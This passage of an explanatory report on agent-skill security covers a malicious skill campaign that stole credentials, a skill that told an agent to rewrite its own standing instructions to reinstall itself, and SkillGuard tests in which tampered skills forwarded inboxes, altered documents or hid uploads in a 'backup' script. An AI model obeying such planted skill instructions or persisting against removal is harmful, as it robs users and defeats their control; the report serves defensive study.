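Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the July campaign's skills and their repositories on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. By then the listings showed more than 1.7 million installs in total. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of people, and the total includes installs from before the attackers altered the files. Copies of the instructions may have remained on users' computers and in other repositories. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that anyone with an installed copy had to remove it by hand.

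Version-bound approval would not have helped users who first installed one of these skills after 11 July. They approved the malicious version, and its hashes would keep matching unless someone changed it. A host would need some other signal to stop loading it, such as a list of withdrawn skills' hashes that marketplaces could publish and hosts could check before loading a skill. This check would stop exact copies but miss a copy with even one character altered, because its hash would be different.

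Deleting the folder may not be enough either. Zenity (2026) describes a different skill, which contained directions for the agent to change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. A user who removes a malicious skill therefore also has to check the files the agent reads at the start of each session. Removal also does not undo a theft, so Zenity Labs advises users who cannot rule out that the July program ran to replace every password and key it could have reached.

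To find out whether they were affected, users need to know which version their agent loaded. *Harnessing Agent Skills* reports that the event records of Claude Code and Codex identify a skill but not its revision, while GitHub Copilot keeps the content of the skills it loads. If a record only names the skill, users cannot tell from it whether their agent loaded the clean files of 5 July or the altered ones of 11 July.

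Teams can keep the missing information themselves. In *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, Trent (2026) suggests installing each skill from a fixed revision, recording its source, hash, owner and last review date, and logging who approved each addition, change and removal. Trent also suggests revoking a skill as soon as it has no owner and reviewing unused skills every three months. A team that hears about a malicious version can then look up its hash in the record and see whether anyone approved it.

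## Can approval rest on the capabilities a skill declares?

Approving an exact version of a skill still requires somebody to read its files. A short declaration of the skill's capabilities would be easier to judge, especially if the host then blocked everything the declaration left out. The closest thing in the standard is the allowed-tools field, which grants permissions but doesn't limit them. A research system called SkillGuard enforces a declaration, and in tests it cut successful attacks by almost half. SkillGuard can't stop a skill from doing harm with its declared capabilities, and nobody has tested the system with people answering its requests.

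### What the allowed-tools field does

Agent Skills' specification warns that support for allowed-tools, its list of pre-approved tools, may vary between hosts. Its example looks like this:

```
allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read
```

A skill's author uses this line to ask the host to let the agent read files and run any git or jq command without checking with the user. The specification doesn't define what hosts must do with the list. Willison (2025), a software developer who read the specification the day after its release, called it "quite heavily under-specified".

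Two papers differ on how Claude Code treats the field. Li and colleagues write that the field names the tools a skill may invoke, and that Claude Code applies it when authorising tool use. Pandey and colleagues write that it removes approval requests for the listed tools and leaves every other tool callable, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code supports this account. Li and colleagues' description isn't strictly wrong, because Claude Code does consult the list when it authorises a call, but a reader could easily take it to mean that unlisted tools can't be called.

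In the pdf-forms skill, the line `allowed-tools: Bash(python *)` would let `list_fields.py` run without an approval request, so a skill with a longer list gets less scrutiny. Someone used to phones, where an app with no permissions can do very little, might wrongly assume that a skill with no list is just as limited.

A pre-approval lasts for only one turn, but that turn can be long, and the pre-approval applies again whenever the agent reinvokes the skill. One of Anthropic's examples, a skill for saving changes with git, is fairly restrictive because it pre-approves three git commands and only the user can start it. Another example summarises a proposed change on GitHub and pre-approves every command of GitHub's command-line tool, including the command to merge the change, which isn't needed for a summary.

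According to Anthropic's current documentation, workspace trust does not control whether the pre-approval field takes effect. Claude Code applies a project skill's pre-approvals even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted, so a user who wants to check them has to do so before starting Claude Code there.

The allowed-tools field matters even more for shell commands embedded in SKILL.md, because these never trigger a permission request. Outside auto mode, Claude Code runs an embedded command only if a rule already allows it, and otherwise abandons the invocation. Anthropic suggests that the skill's author pre-approve the command in allowed-tools. The author then both writes the command and grants permission for it, although the user's own rules for blocking or asking still take precedence.

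Other hosts treat the field differently. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, stated in May 2026 that the field has no effect there. A skill run through the SDK loses only the pre-approval. Li and colleagues worry that such a skill gets the tools the application grants instead of the ones its author specified, but the author's list wouldn't have limited its tools in Claude Code either. Docker's agent has a similarly named field, allowed_tools, that does restrict tools. A skill that runs as an isolated sub-agent can use only those of the parent agent's tools that match the list.

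| Host | Effect of the list |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Listed tools run without a request for one turn; the others stay available |
| Claude Code, where an organisation permits only its own permission rules | None for personal and project skills |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | None (as of May 2026) |
| Docker's agent, for isolated skills | The skill can use only the listed tools |

A user who sees `allowed-tools: Read` in a skill's header can't tell what it means without knowing the host. In Docker's agent, an equivalent entry could limit an isolated skill to reading files. In Claude Code, `Read` lets the agent skip some permission requests but leaves the shell available.

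Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, that removes tools while a skill is active. An honest author could use it to block a formatting skill from using the shell, which would help if a malicious document tried to misdirect the agent. The restriction ends when the user sends another message, though the skill's instructions stay in the context. The field also isn't part of the standard, which lets an author ask for fewer approval requests but has no field for giving up a tool. Uploading a skill that contains `disallowed-tools` to Anthropic's claude.ai fails with an error.

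### How accurate are published declarations?

Only 770 (12.7%) of the 6,061 marketplace listings whose headers Pandey and colleagues could parse used the allowed-tools field to pre-approve any tool. The researchers compared these 770 lists with the capabilities their scanner had inferred from the skills' files, across five kinds of capability that both the field and the scanner could express.

| Compared with the skill's files, the list | Listings | Share of the 770 |
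|---|---|---|
| Matches | 166 | 22% |
| Only leaves capabilities out | 300 | 39% |
| Only includes unneeded capabilities | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |

Of the lists, 457 understated what the skill could do and 304 overstated it. A list can do both, by leaving out a tool the skill needs and naming one it doesn't. Skill authors tended to omit shell commands and network access, and to list file reading unnecessarily.

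Capability lists were more common on ClawHub than on skillsmp, but less accurate. They appeared in 17.7% of ClawHub listings, compared with 9.9% on skillsmp. Of those lists, 88% on ClawHub understated the skill's capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

The sandbox runs only weakly support the same conclusion, because most had no control. Of the listings that declared capabilities, 91 were recorded using at least one of the comparable ones, and 54 of those used one that the author hadn't declared.

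"Understate" is a slightly unfair word for some of these lists. Under the specification, the field lists the tools that should run without an approval request, not everything the skill needs. An author may leave out the shell as a precaution, so that the host asks before each command. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the field was never a full statement of capabilities. Provided the scanner's labels are roughly right, their figure of 59% is good evidence that an approver can't use the field to judge what a skill can do, but it is poor evidence that authors are careless or dishonest.

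The two errors also differ in their effects. If pdf-forms listed only file reading, a person who read the header might approve it without realising that it runs a script. The host would still ask before running the script, so the user could refuse then. If pdf-forms listed a tool for sending data over the network, which it never uses, the host would no longer ask before using that tool. This would make no difference in normal use, but if a PDF contained hidden text telling the agent to send the form somewhere, the agent could obey without the user being asked.

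In Claude Code's auto mode, the user normally gets no permission request, even for tools the skill's author left out of the header, so they may have only a misleading header to judge the skill by.

Pandey and colleagues cite studies that found the opposite pattern in Android apps, browser extensions and voice-assistant skills, whose developers mostly asked for more permissions than they needed. The difference comes from enforcement. If an Android app tries to use the camera without having requested it, the call fails, and the developer notices and adds the request. An unnecessary request breaks nothing, so it tends to stay. Leaving a tool off an agent skill's list doesn't cause a similar failure, because the agent can still use the tool, at worst after a permission prompt.

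Authors can't use the field to declare some capabilities, such as reading passwords, keys or environment variables. The optional compatibility field takes up to 500 characters of free text, and one of the specification's examples mentions internet access. Claude Code accepts this text but does nothing with it, and a scanner can't reliably compare prose with what the files do.

An approver may learn little even from an accurate list of capabilities. A skill that lists the shell can use it to read files, contact the network and start other programs. The approver learns only that the skill might do almost anything, which was already true of the agent.

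### Enforcing the declaration

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to phone permissions. Each skill has a manifest, a separate file listing the permissions the skill needs. SkillGuard checks every tool call against these permissions before the host carries it out. It does so through hooks, which are commands that a host runs at fixed points, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. A host that offers these hooks needs only a table that translates its tool names into SkillGuard's permissions.

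An entry in a manifest names a capability and an effect, which is to allow the action, ask the user to confirm it, or deny it. It can also carry constraints, such as keeping file access inside the working folder or refusing commands that match a certain pattern. A simplified, invented manifest for a skill that edits Word documents might contain:

```
read files          allow      working folder only
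write files         allow      working folder only
run shell commands  confirm
```

The permissions fall into eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, execution, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own tools and configuration. Each permission also has a protection level, which depends on the action as well as on what it touches:

| Permission | Protection level |
|---|---|
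| Fetch a web page | Normal |
| Read source code | Normal |
| Write a file | Dangerous |
| Send data to a website | Dangerous |
| Publish code to a remote repository | System |
| Install a hook | System |

A fourth level, redact, applies to secrets. Unlike allowed-tools, this vocabulary has terms for both credentials and environment variables.

To test the vocabulary, two of the researchers read 1,260 skills from SkillsMP and marked every instruction to act on a particular resource, such as a file or an outside service. The vocabulary had a category for 1,407 of the 1,408 resources they recorded (99.93%). This is less impressive than it looks, because the categories are broad ("file" alone covers a quarter of the resources) and 476 of the skills had no such instruction and were excluded. Still, the test shows that a fairly short list of terms can describe most of what skills are told to use.

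At each tool call, SkillGuard works as follows:

1. It translates the call into a capability, such as reading a file.
2. It looks for that capability among the session's permissions. These combine default rules for the workspace, the manifests of the loaded skills and any approvals the user has given.
3. If the capability is missing, the call falls outside the constraints, or the permission is classed as dangerous, SkillGuard refers the call to the user.
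4. Otherwise the call can go ahead.
5. If the call is a shell command, SkillGuard makes a further check before it runs. A second agent, which can only read, examines the command and any scripts in the workspace that it refers to. It works out what they would do, and SkillGuard checks each of those capabilities too. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

The paper is inconsistent about step 3. In one passage, undeclared actions are referred to the user, while in another SkillGuard blocks them outright, as it did in the tests. Blocking protects a user who would have approved a harmful action, but it also stops a harmless action that the manifest's author forgot to declare.

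If followed literally, Step 3 would also interrupt the user with requests during many routine tasks. Reading an ordinary file counts as dangerous, and so do 611 of the 1,157 permission needs that the researchers sorted by level in the marketplace sample.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the shell analysis with a skill called docx, which edits Word documents. It unpacks the document, changes it with a Python script that the agent writes, and repacks it. Its manifest covers this work but includes no permission to send data over the network. An attacker then adds a plausible instruction to back up the document by running `file_backup.py`, but the script uploads the document to the attacker's server.

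SkillGuard allows the agent's legitimate steps. When the agent reaches the backup step, it asks to run the script. A host that checked only the command would find a Python script with a reassuring name. SkillGuard's second agent opens the script, finds the upload, and reports that the script needs permission to send data to the web. The manifest doesn't include that permission, so SkillGuard blocks the command before it starts.

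This partly addresses the main weakness shown by Cherny's ransomware demonstration, in which the approval request covered a command but not the effects of the script behind it. The analysis could detect that a helper script downloads and runs a program, but it couldn't examine the program before it was downloaded. If the manifest allowed both downloading and running programs, the ransomware might still run.

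### How well SkillGuard worked

The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 skills from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with tampered ones. Contextual attacks, like the backup step, blend into the skill's normal work. Obvious attacks pursue the same goal openly. In the docx skill, for instance, the obvious version runs a script that downloads and executes code from elsewhere. A language model used each run's records to judge whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task.

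The three agents ran on small or older models: Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini CLI, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex CLI and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Each cell gives the result without SkillGuard, then with it. The task success figures come from runs during the contextual attacks.

| Agent | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78.0% → 54.0% | 56.0% → 36.0% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
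| Codex CLI | 24.0% → 6.0% | 48.0% → 14.0% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code | 4.0% → 2.0% | 6.0% → 4.0% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| Overall | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

The overall figures combine agents with very different results. For Claude Code, successful contextual attacks fell only from two to one, which is almost no evidence about SkillGuard's effect there. Pan and colleagues attribute the low number without SkillGuard partly to caution, because this agent often refused suspicious steps or stopped to ask. It also finished fewer multi-step tasks in general, including those set by attackers. In Gemini CLI, more than half the contextual attacks still succeeded with SkillGuard on.

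Codex CLI gained the most protection from SkillGuard but also had the largest drop in completed tasks, from 40 of 41 without it to 32 with it. The paper calls this a slight decrease in one place and "noticeable but acceptable" in another, but a user who loses a fifth of their tasks might well turn the system off. Pan and colleagues suggest that SkillGuard blocked some legitimate actions because the manifests didn't include them. If so, even people who studied the skills carefully missed some of the actions the skills needed.

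SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens on average. Its effect on running time depended on how the agent responded to a refusal. Claude Code tended to stop and finished 43% sooner on average, while Codex CLI looked for another way to proceed and took 92% longer.

The researchers wrote the manifests themselves, from the safe versions of the skills, and this is the most important limit on these results. Two of them read each SKILL.md independently, ran the skills where this helped, and settled their disagreements. The attackers in the test could change a skill's instructions and scripts but not its permissions. A malicious author who publishes a new skill also writes its permissions. That author could describe the upload in `file_backup.py` as an online backup and declare permission to send data, and SkillGuard would then find nothing undeclared.

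The tests therefore fit a situation where someone trustworthy wrote the manifest and an attacker later altered the skill. A hash of every file would catch that tampering too, although the user would then have to judge the change. SkillGuard should add more when no file has changed. In AIR's experiment, the new instructions came from a rewritten web page, which a hash of the folder doesn't cover. SkillGuard checks an action the same way whatever prompted it, but nobody has reported testing it against such an attack.

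The researchers also approved every declared permission automatically, so the results involved no human judgment. They call the measured protection a lower bound because a real user might refuse something suspicious, which is reasonable for declared actions. But if a finished product asked the user about undeclared actions, as one passage of the paper describes, the user could approve an attack that the tests blocked, and protection could be lower than measured.

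The sample may also be smaller than 50 suggests. The manifests contain 171 entries in total and 7.4 on average, so there are about 23 manifests. Several of the test cases probably share a skill.

### Harm within the declared capabilities

A permission describes a kind of action, not its purpose. In the earlier notation, enforcement removes *A* \ *D*, the actions a skill didn't declare, but leaves all of *D* available. Checking the declaration more strictly therefore won't block a harmful action that belongs to *D*.

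Pan and colleagues found that attacks could get past SkillGuard using only permissions the skill needed for its ordinary work. One tampered email skill contained an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding uses the same two permissions as sending an ordinary email, which the skill needed to be useful. In another case, the attacker instructed the docx skill to replace politically sensitive words in the user's document. The agent read and wrote a file, as it would for any edit.

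The researchers propose finer permissions that name the web domains a skill may contact. This would help if a skill like docx legitimately needed the network, because an upload to a stranger's server would still stand out. It wouldn't help with the email skill, because the user's own message and the mass forwarding could both go through the same approved email service. SkillGuard would have to restrict the recipients instead, but the right recipients change with every task and only the user knows who they are.

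In the docx case, permissions could not distinguish a good edit from a bad one, so the user could find the changed words only by checking the document. A skill can also mislead without using any tool. If its instructions slant the advice in the agent's reply, SkillGuard has no tool call to check.

Using several skills together may create another gap. SkillGuard keeps one set of permissions for the session and adds each skill's manifest when the skill loads. Pan and colleagues describe no rule limiting a permission to the skill that declared it. If a user loads the email skill and then the tampered docx skill, the session would already have permission to send data, and `file_backup.py` might pass the check that would otherwise have stopped it. This is hard to fix because the instructions of both skills sit in the same context, and the host can't always trace a call to the skill that led to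 it.

### Who should write the declaration?

Skill authors are the obvious people to declare a skill's capabilities, since they know what it is meant to do. Pandey and colleagues report four proposals in the standard's repository for new header fields that would cover environment access, credentials, capabilities and required permissions. If the standard adopts one, their figures can serve as a baseline for measuring whether skill authors use it and how accurately.

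Without enforcement, few authors would probably fill in new fields, as happened with allowed-tools. Enforcement would give authors a reason to declare everything their skills need, but it would also give them the incentive phone developers had to request too much. Authors lose users when a skill fails because it lacks a permission, and they lose little by asking for a few extra. Approvers could end up with declarations that are complete but too broad to help them.

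Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor should derive the declaration from the skill's files. The assessor would list each capability in a profile, with the evidence for it and any doubts, tie the profile to the exact version inspected, and sign it so that users can check who issued it. In their invented example, a skill's script reads a report, takes an access token from an environment variable and sends the report to an outside service. The profile lists shell use, file reading, credential access and network access. It also lists what the reviewer should check, including how sensitive the report is, what the token allows, and whether the user's organisation has approved the destination.

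An approver could do much more with this than with `allowed-tools: Bash`. It would also guard against a malicious author who writes a misleading manifest, provided the assessor reads the files correctly. But the assessor would share the weaknesses of any scanner, and one sandbox run exercises only part of a skill. Wu, Nan and colleagues proposed SkillScope in 2026 to hold skills to the least privilege they need, and its approach could be used to test more widely. Pandey and colleagues report that it generated 16,743 user tasks for skills from the same two marketplaces and replayed those its analysis had selected.

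A marketplace could use such profiles to decide which skills a person should read. Pandey and colleagues found that 628 of the 6,309 listings in their sample (10%) combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who gets instructions into the untrusted content could use such a skill to steal the private data, even if the skill's author meant no harm. A marketplace could realistically have people read 628 folders, but it might not manage all 6,309.

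Pandey and colleagues have not built or tested a system for issuing these profiles, and the company behind the study sells scanning, so it would gain from demand for them. The proposal still seems the best of the three in theory, because the declaration would no longer come from the person with the most reason to distort it. The researchers leave open whether users would make better decisions with a profile at installation than with repeated requests during use.

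## What does approving a skill's use cover, and how long should the approval last?

Approving a skill's activation lets its instructions into the agent's context, where they usually stay for the rest of the session. It doesn't cover the agent's later actions, because the agent hasn't chosen them yet. The host can ask the user about those actions later, and each answer can apply to a single command, for a session or indefinitely. The safety of a long-lasting approval depends on how closely it matches what the user saw.

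### What the user sees before a skill loads

In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the model loads a skill by calling a tool named `activate_skill`. According to Google's *Activate skill tool (activate_skill)*, the tool's one argument is the skill's name. The host then asks the user to confirm. Google's *Agent Skills* lists what the request contains: the skill's name, its purpose, and the path of the folder the agent will gain access to. For pdf-forms, with invented wording, it might look like this:

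```
Activate skill: pdf-forms
Purpose: Lists the fields of a PDF form and fills them in.
Folder:  /home/ana/taxes/.gemini/skills/pdf-forms
```

If the user approves, the host adds the body of SKILL.md and an outline of the skill's folder to the conversation. It also adds the folder to the paths the agent may read, as Google explains.

At invocation, the user can compare the approval request with the task they have just set, which nobody could do at installation. Someone who has typed "Tell Maria I'll send the PDF tomorrow" can see that sending the message doesn't need a form-filling skill, and refuse. They might also notice a skill they don't remember installing.

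The request can't list the skill's actions because the agent has read only the name and description at that point, not the step that runs `list_fields.py`. A host could show the user all of SKILL.md, but the user would still have to predict what the agent will do with it. The folder path is the most concrete part of the request, but it covers only the skill's own files, so the user can't tell from it which tax documents the agent will open.

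A refusal also has limits, because the agent keeps its tools and can attempt the task without the skill. In Claude Code, an author can set up a skill, such as one that publishes a website, so that only the user can activate it. According to Anthropic, if the model tries to activate such a skill, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to reproduce the steps another way. The software enforces only the block, so the model could still disregard the instruction.

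### When hosts ask, and what a yes brings in

Gemini CLI asks for permission each time the agent triggers a skill, according to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*. It also requires a separate confirmation when a user installs a skill from a remote address.

*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) describes an October 2025 experiment in which Claude Code also asked before using a skill. Users can now write rules that allow or block particular skills. An allow rule such as `Skill(pdf-forms)` lets the model activate that skill without asking the user.

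Typing a skill's name after a slash in Claude Code can also count as approval. At the start of a message, `/pdf-forms` runs the skill. After other text, the same command doesn't run the skill immediately but gives the model permission to run it. Few people would guess that the slash grants this permission. Anthropic points out that a user who only wants to mention the skill has to leave the slash off.

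Mistral's Vibe treats loading a skill as a tool call. Its strictest mode asks for approval before any tool runs, so it should also ask before loading a skill. The default mode asks about shell commands and "other sensitive tools", but Mistral doesn't specify whether loading a skill is sensitive. Users can set most tools individually to ask, run or refuse, so they should be able to require approval for loading skills.

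Approving a skill's activation also grants different things in different products. In Gemini CLI, it adds read access to the skill's folder. In Claude Code, it can add the skill's pre-approved tools for one turn and start hooks. For example, a skill's header can define a hook that runs a command before every file edit, and Anthropic states that such a hook stays active until the session ends. A user who activates a skill for one tax form may therefore have its command run before every file edit all afternoon, while they work on something else.

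Asking for approval again at every activation may add little control within a session. In Claude Code, a skill's instructions stay in the conversation after the first activation. If the model activates the skill again and the text is the same, Claude Code only adds a note that the skill is already loaded. In a host that works this way, refusing the second request would not remove the instructions.

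Asking at the first activation in a session, and again if the skill has changed, would be more useful. For example, when a user signs in to Claude Code with a claude.ai account, the host downloads that account's skills, checks for new versions about every ten minutes during active use, and updates changed skills without restarting the session. A skill's instructions might therefore change after the user has approved it, and a rule that contains only the skill's name would still match.

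### From one command to every project

Approvals after a skill's activation are for tool calls. Hosts let the user choose how long some of these approvals last, and the host or the skill's author sets the duration of the others.

| The grant lasts for | Example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One action | "Yes" in Claude Code | The action shown |
| One turn | A skill's own grants in ConnectOnion | Commands that match the skill's pattern |
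| One session | A file-edit approval in Claude Code | Later edits until the session ends |
| One project | "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command in Claude Code | Matching commands in every later session in that repository |
| All projects, until removed | An allow rule in a user's own Claude Code settings | Matching calls wherever the user works |

A one-action grant is the easiest to understand. If the user allows `python scripts/list_fields.py tax.pdf` once, the next form brings another request.

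A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next. ConnectOnion, a small project for building agents, uses this unit for grants that come from skills. ConnectOnion's *Permissions* gives the example of a skill for saving changes with git:

1. In turn 3, the user allows file writing for the session.
2. In turn 5, the user types `/commit`. The software saves a copy of the current permissions, then adds a grant for commands that start with `git`.
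3. During that turn the agent can run `git status` and write files without asking. It has no grant for `pytest`, a program that runs tests.
4. When the turn ends, the software restores the saved copy. File writing is still allowed, but git commands need approval again.

The copy ensures that a skill's temporary grant can't erase or outlast the user's own decisions. Taken literally, the published code would also discard any session grant the user gave during turn 5, since the saved copy doesn't contain it. The user would then have to answer one extra request, which is fairly harmless. *Module skill*, the documentation of a similar tool, describes a grant that ends as soon as the skill finishes running. This suits a skill that runs as a separate operation with a clear end, but it would be hard to apply to instructions that stay in the agent's context.

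In Claude Code, an approval for file edits ends with the session, while "don't ask again" for a shell command can create a rule for the whole repository. Anthropic explains that the rule also applies to sessions started in subfolders and to linked copies of the repository used for parallel work. In Anthropic's example, the user approves `npm test *`, which covers the project's test command with any options. What that command does depends on the project's files, which can change after the approval. A lasting rule for a skill's script has the same weakness unless the host also checks the script's hash.

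reyn, another small project, lets users store approvals for particular paths. A skill must declare any file access it needs beyond the defaults, and the software asks about it when the skill starts. In the example in reyn's *Permission model*, a skill needs to write to `/tmp/output`. The user can allow this for the current run, for this skill and this exact path in later runs, or for this skill anywhere in the parent folder. They can also refuse.

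The parent-folder option is broader than it may look. For `/tmp/output`, it covers `/tmp`, where many programs keep temporary files, and all its subfolders. The exact-path option lasts just as long but covers much less.

How long an approval lasts is a poor measure of its risk unless you also know what it covers. Permanent permission to write one report file could easily be safer than an hour's permission to run any command.

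### What "allow this session" includes

In ConnectOnion, the approvals a user gives directly are broader than the ones skills receive. If the user approves `npm install` for the session, the software allows every shell command until the session ends. The stated reason is that developers don't want to approve each test and git command separately, but the approval also covers commands that delete files.

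SkillGuard, the research system that checks tool calls against a skill's manifest, has a narrower rule. When a permission needs confirmation, the user can choose "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Deny". The session option creates a grant that copies the constraints from the original entry. Pan and colleagues explain that this stops repeated requests without adding to the files or other resources that the permission covers.

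Suppose a skill writes monthly reports. Its manifest requires confirmation for writing files and limits writing to the project's `reports/` folder. The agent asks to write `reports/june.docx`, and the user doesn't want to be asked again. The table compares SkillGuard's session grant with reyn's exact-path grant and ConnectOnion's session grant for the same tool.

| Later request to write | reyn, exact path | SkillGuard, copied constraint | ConnectOnion, whole tool |
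|---|---|---|---|
| `reports/june.docx` again | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| `reports/july.docx` | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| `.bashrc` in the home folder | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last row matters most because many systems run the commands in `.bashrc` whenever the user opens a terminal, so an agent that can write there can add a command that will still run after the session ends. Under both SkillGuard and reyn, approval for a report would not cover that file.

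SkillGuard's session grant is only as narrow as the manifest constraint it copies. If the manifest said "working folder only", the grant would cover every file in the project, even though the user had seen only `june.docx`. If the manifest entry had no constraints, the grant would have none to copy. A good approval request would therefore show both the current file and the limit that will apply to later ones, such as "any file in `reports/`".

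For routine file work, copying a narrow constraint seems a better compromise than the exact-path grant in the table, which would require a new request every month, or the whole-tool grant, which allows far more than the task requires.

### Which skill is the request for?

A grant that is narrow in time and scope can still be used by a skill the user didn't mean to approve. Suppose pdf-forms and a skill for managing email are both active. While filling in the tax form, the user allows Python commands for the session. Later, the email skill's instructions lead the agent to run `python scripts/export_contacts.py`. The host runs it because the grant covers Python commands, even though the user never considered contacts when giving it.

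Several skills can be active from the first message. According to Anthropic, a user can start a message in Claude Code's terminal with up to six skills, so `/write-tests /fix-issue 123` loads both. If one skill pre-approves a tool, the agent may also use that tool for the other skill's work during that turn, because both skills' instructions are in the same context.

The order in which Anthropic's toolkit for building agents checks a tool call shows why the host doesn't separate them. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists five steps:

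1. Run the developer's hooks, which can block the call.
2. Block the call if a deny rule matches.
3. Apply the permission mode, which may approve the call.
4. Approve the call if an allow rule matches.
5. Otherwise, put the decision to the application, which can ask the user.

These steps depend on the tool, its input and the current settings. None of them looks up which skill led to the call.

Labeling each grant with its source doesn't solve this by itself. Pan and colleagues' SkillGuard records a source for every permission, which can be the session's defaults, a named skill or the user. This helps someone trace a permission's origin later. But the check compares the call with the permission's capability and constraints, and a user's approval is labeled "user-grant", without the name of the skill that prompted the approval request.

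Better records may not be enough either, because a call can have more than one cause. The model reads the user's request, the two skills and earlier results before it chooses an action. A host could ask the model to name the responsible skill, but a malicious skill could instruct the model to name a trusted one.

A host could more easily tie tool calls to a particular skill by running each skill in isolation. Claude Code can run a skill in a subagent, a separate agent with its own context, which receives the skill's instructions but not the conversation. The instructions then have to contain everything the subagent needs, which is a problem because many tasks depend on what the user said earlier. Isolation also doesn't reset permissions automatically. In Anthropic's toolkit, subagents inherit the parent's more permissive modes, such as automatic approval of file edits, and developers can't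 override this for a single subagent.

reyn applies the separation to the grants themselves. It stores each approval under the skill's name, the operation and the path, so permission for one skill to write to `/tmp/foo` doesn't let another do so. This holds even when a trusted skill starts a second skill to do part of its work. The second skill has to ask for its own file access.

For passwords and access keys, reyn uses an intersection. If *P* is the set of credentials the first skill can use and *R* is the set the second skill declares, the second skill gets

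*P* ∩ *R*

In reyn's example, the first skill has keys for GitHub, the payment service Stripe and the monitoring service Datadog. The second declares that it needs GitHub and the messaging service Slack, but it receives only the GitHub key because the first skill has no Slack key to pass on. This protects against a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

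However, this protection applies only if a skill's author declares the list. Otherwise, the second skill can use every credential the first one has. The project keeps this default so that older skills continue to work, but it gives the least careful authors' skills the widest access.

### Sessions that last for days

A session grant has no fixed length. One user might close the program after twenty minutes, while another leaves it open from Monday to Friday. For the second user, the grant is close to permanent, although they probably had one task in mind when they chose it.

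A session can continue from one project into another. Claude Code's `/cd` command moves a session to another folder and applies that folder's settings, but Anthropic states that the conversation continues. Instructions from a skill used in the first project can therefore still be in the context when the agent starts on the second. If the user hasn't trusted the new folder before, Claude Code asks whether to trust what it would add.

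In a long conversation, a permission can also outlast the instructions that went with it. When Claude Code shortens a conversation to free space, it restores the skills used in it, starting with the most recent. It keeps the first 5,000 tokens of each skill and at most 25,000 in total, so five long skills can leave no room for a sixth. For example, a skill might have 8,000 tokens of instructions that end with a rule against overwriting original files. The agent may lose that rule when the conversation is shortened, but if the user has allowed file edits for the session, that approval still applies.

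Anthropic advises skill authors to put the most important instructions near the top of SKILL.md. This reduces the problem for carefully written skills, but a user who needs a firm limit should put it in a permission rule.

Hosts could end session grants before the user closes the program. SkillGuard's permission format already has an optional expiry time, so a host built on it could end a grant after an hour, for example. A host could also end a grant when the user moves to another project or when the skill that prompted the grant drops out of the context. The last option would require the host to know which skill prompted the grant, which brings back the attribution problem. A time limit avoids that problem. It would sometimes interrupt a long task, but only with a request the user has seen before.

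One turn is a reasonable default for access that a skill needs during a single task. The approval then ends without the user having to remember to revoke it, and their next message shows that they are back at the keyboard. A session grant makes more sense for repeated work within a narrow limit, such as saving reports in one folder. Grants that outlast the session should name an exact action or path and lapse if the script that uses them changes.

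### Approvals that carry over

Schmotz and colleagues found that a remembered approval for a harmless action could carry over to a closely related harmful one. This happens because the user is judging the command on the screen, but the host derives a rule from that decision and later applies it to commands the user hasn't seen.

Claude Code now limits which approvals it offers to remember. According to Anthropic, the "don't ask again" and session options appear only when the request can show the user everything those options would allow. Otherwise the user can approve the action once or write a rule by hand. It isn't clear whether Anthropic introduced this limit because of the experiment.

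Claude Code is also designed to keep a remembered approval from covering other commands. If a user approves the joined command `git status && npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, because it already lets `git status` run without approval. A rule for one command doesn't cover another command joined to it, and a general rule for `find`, a program that searches for files, doesn't cover a search that deletes what it finds.

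These measures help when a rule would cover more than the user could see, but they don't ensure that the user understands what is on the screen. For example, the development tool `devbox` runs whatever command comes after `run`. Anthropic warns that the rule `devbox run *` would match `devbox run rm -rf .`, which calls a program for deleting files and folders. A user who doesn't know how `devbox` works could read the full rule and think it only gives permission to use one development tool.

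In the mode that uses a classifier, Vibe reuses an earlier approval from the session only for the same call, and it checks for that approval before the classifier considers anything else. Mistral states that Vibe also asks before a tool reads or edits a file named `.env`, which often contains passwords, even if the user has set that tool to run always, unless the user has specifically listed the path as allowed.

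Claude Code users can create similar exceptions. The host checks deny rules first, then ask rules, which require it to ask the user, and then allow rules. If a user has an ask rule for `git push`, which sends changes to a shared repository, the host will still ask before running it, even if the user earlier approved all git commands. Anthropic reports fixing a bug that let users' allow rules and skills' pre-approvals bypass an organisation's ask rules.

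Users can also forget which approvals they have saved. The `/permissions` command in Claude Code lists every rule and the settings file it comes from, and if the user removes one while the agent is working, the change applies from the next tool call. A user who can't recall why a rule allows an action can delete it with little inconvenience, since the host will usually ask again. Rules that block an action or make the host ask first need more care, because deleting one removes a protection.

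## Which steps should wait for a person's confirmation?

A step should wait for a person's confirmation if a mistake would be serious and hard to fix, or if only the user knows whether they want it done. A host can often handle other steps without asking, by limiting the damage they can do or by having a second model review them.

### Six tests for a sensitive step

A step confirmation asks the user to allow one particular action before it happens. Any of these is a good reason for the host to ask:

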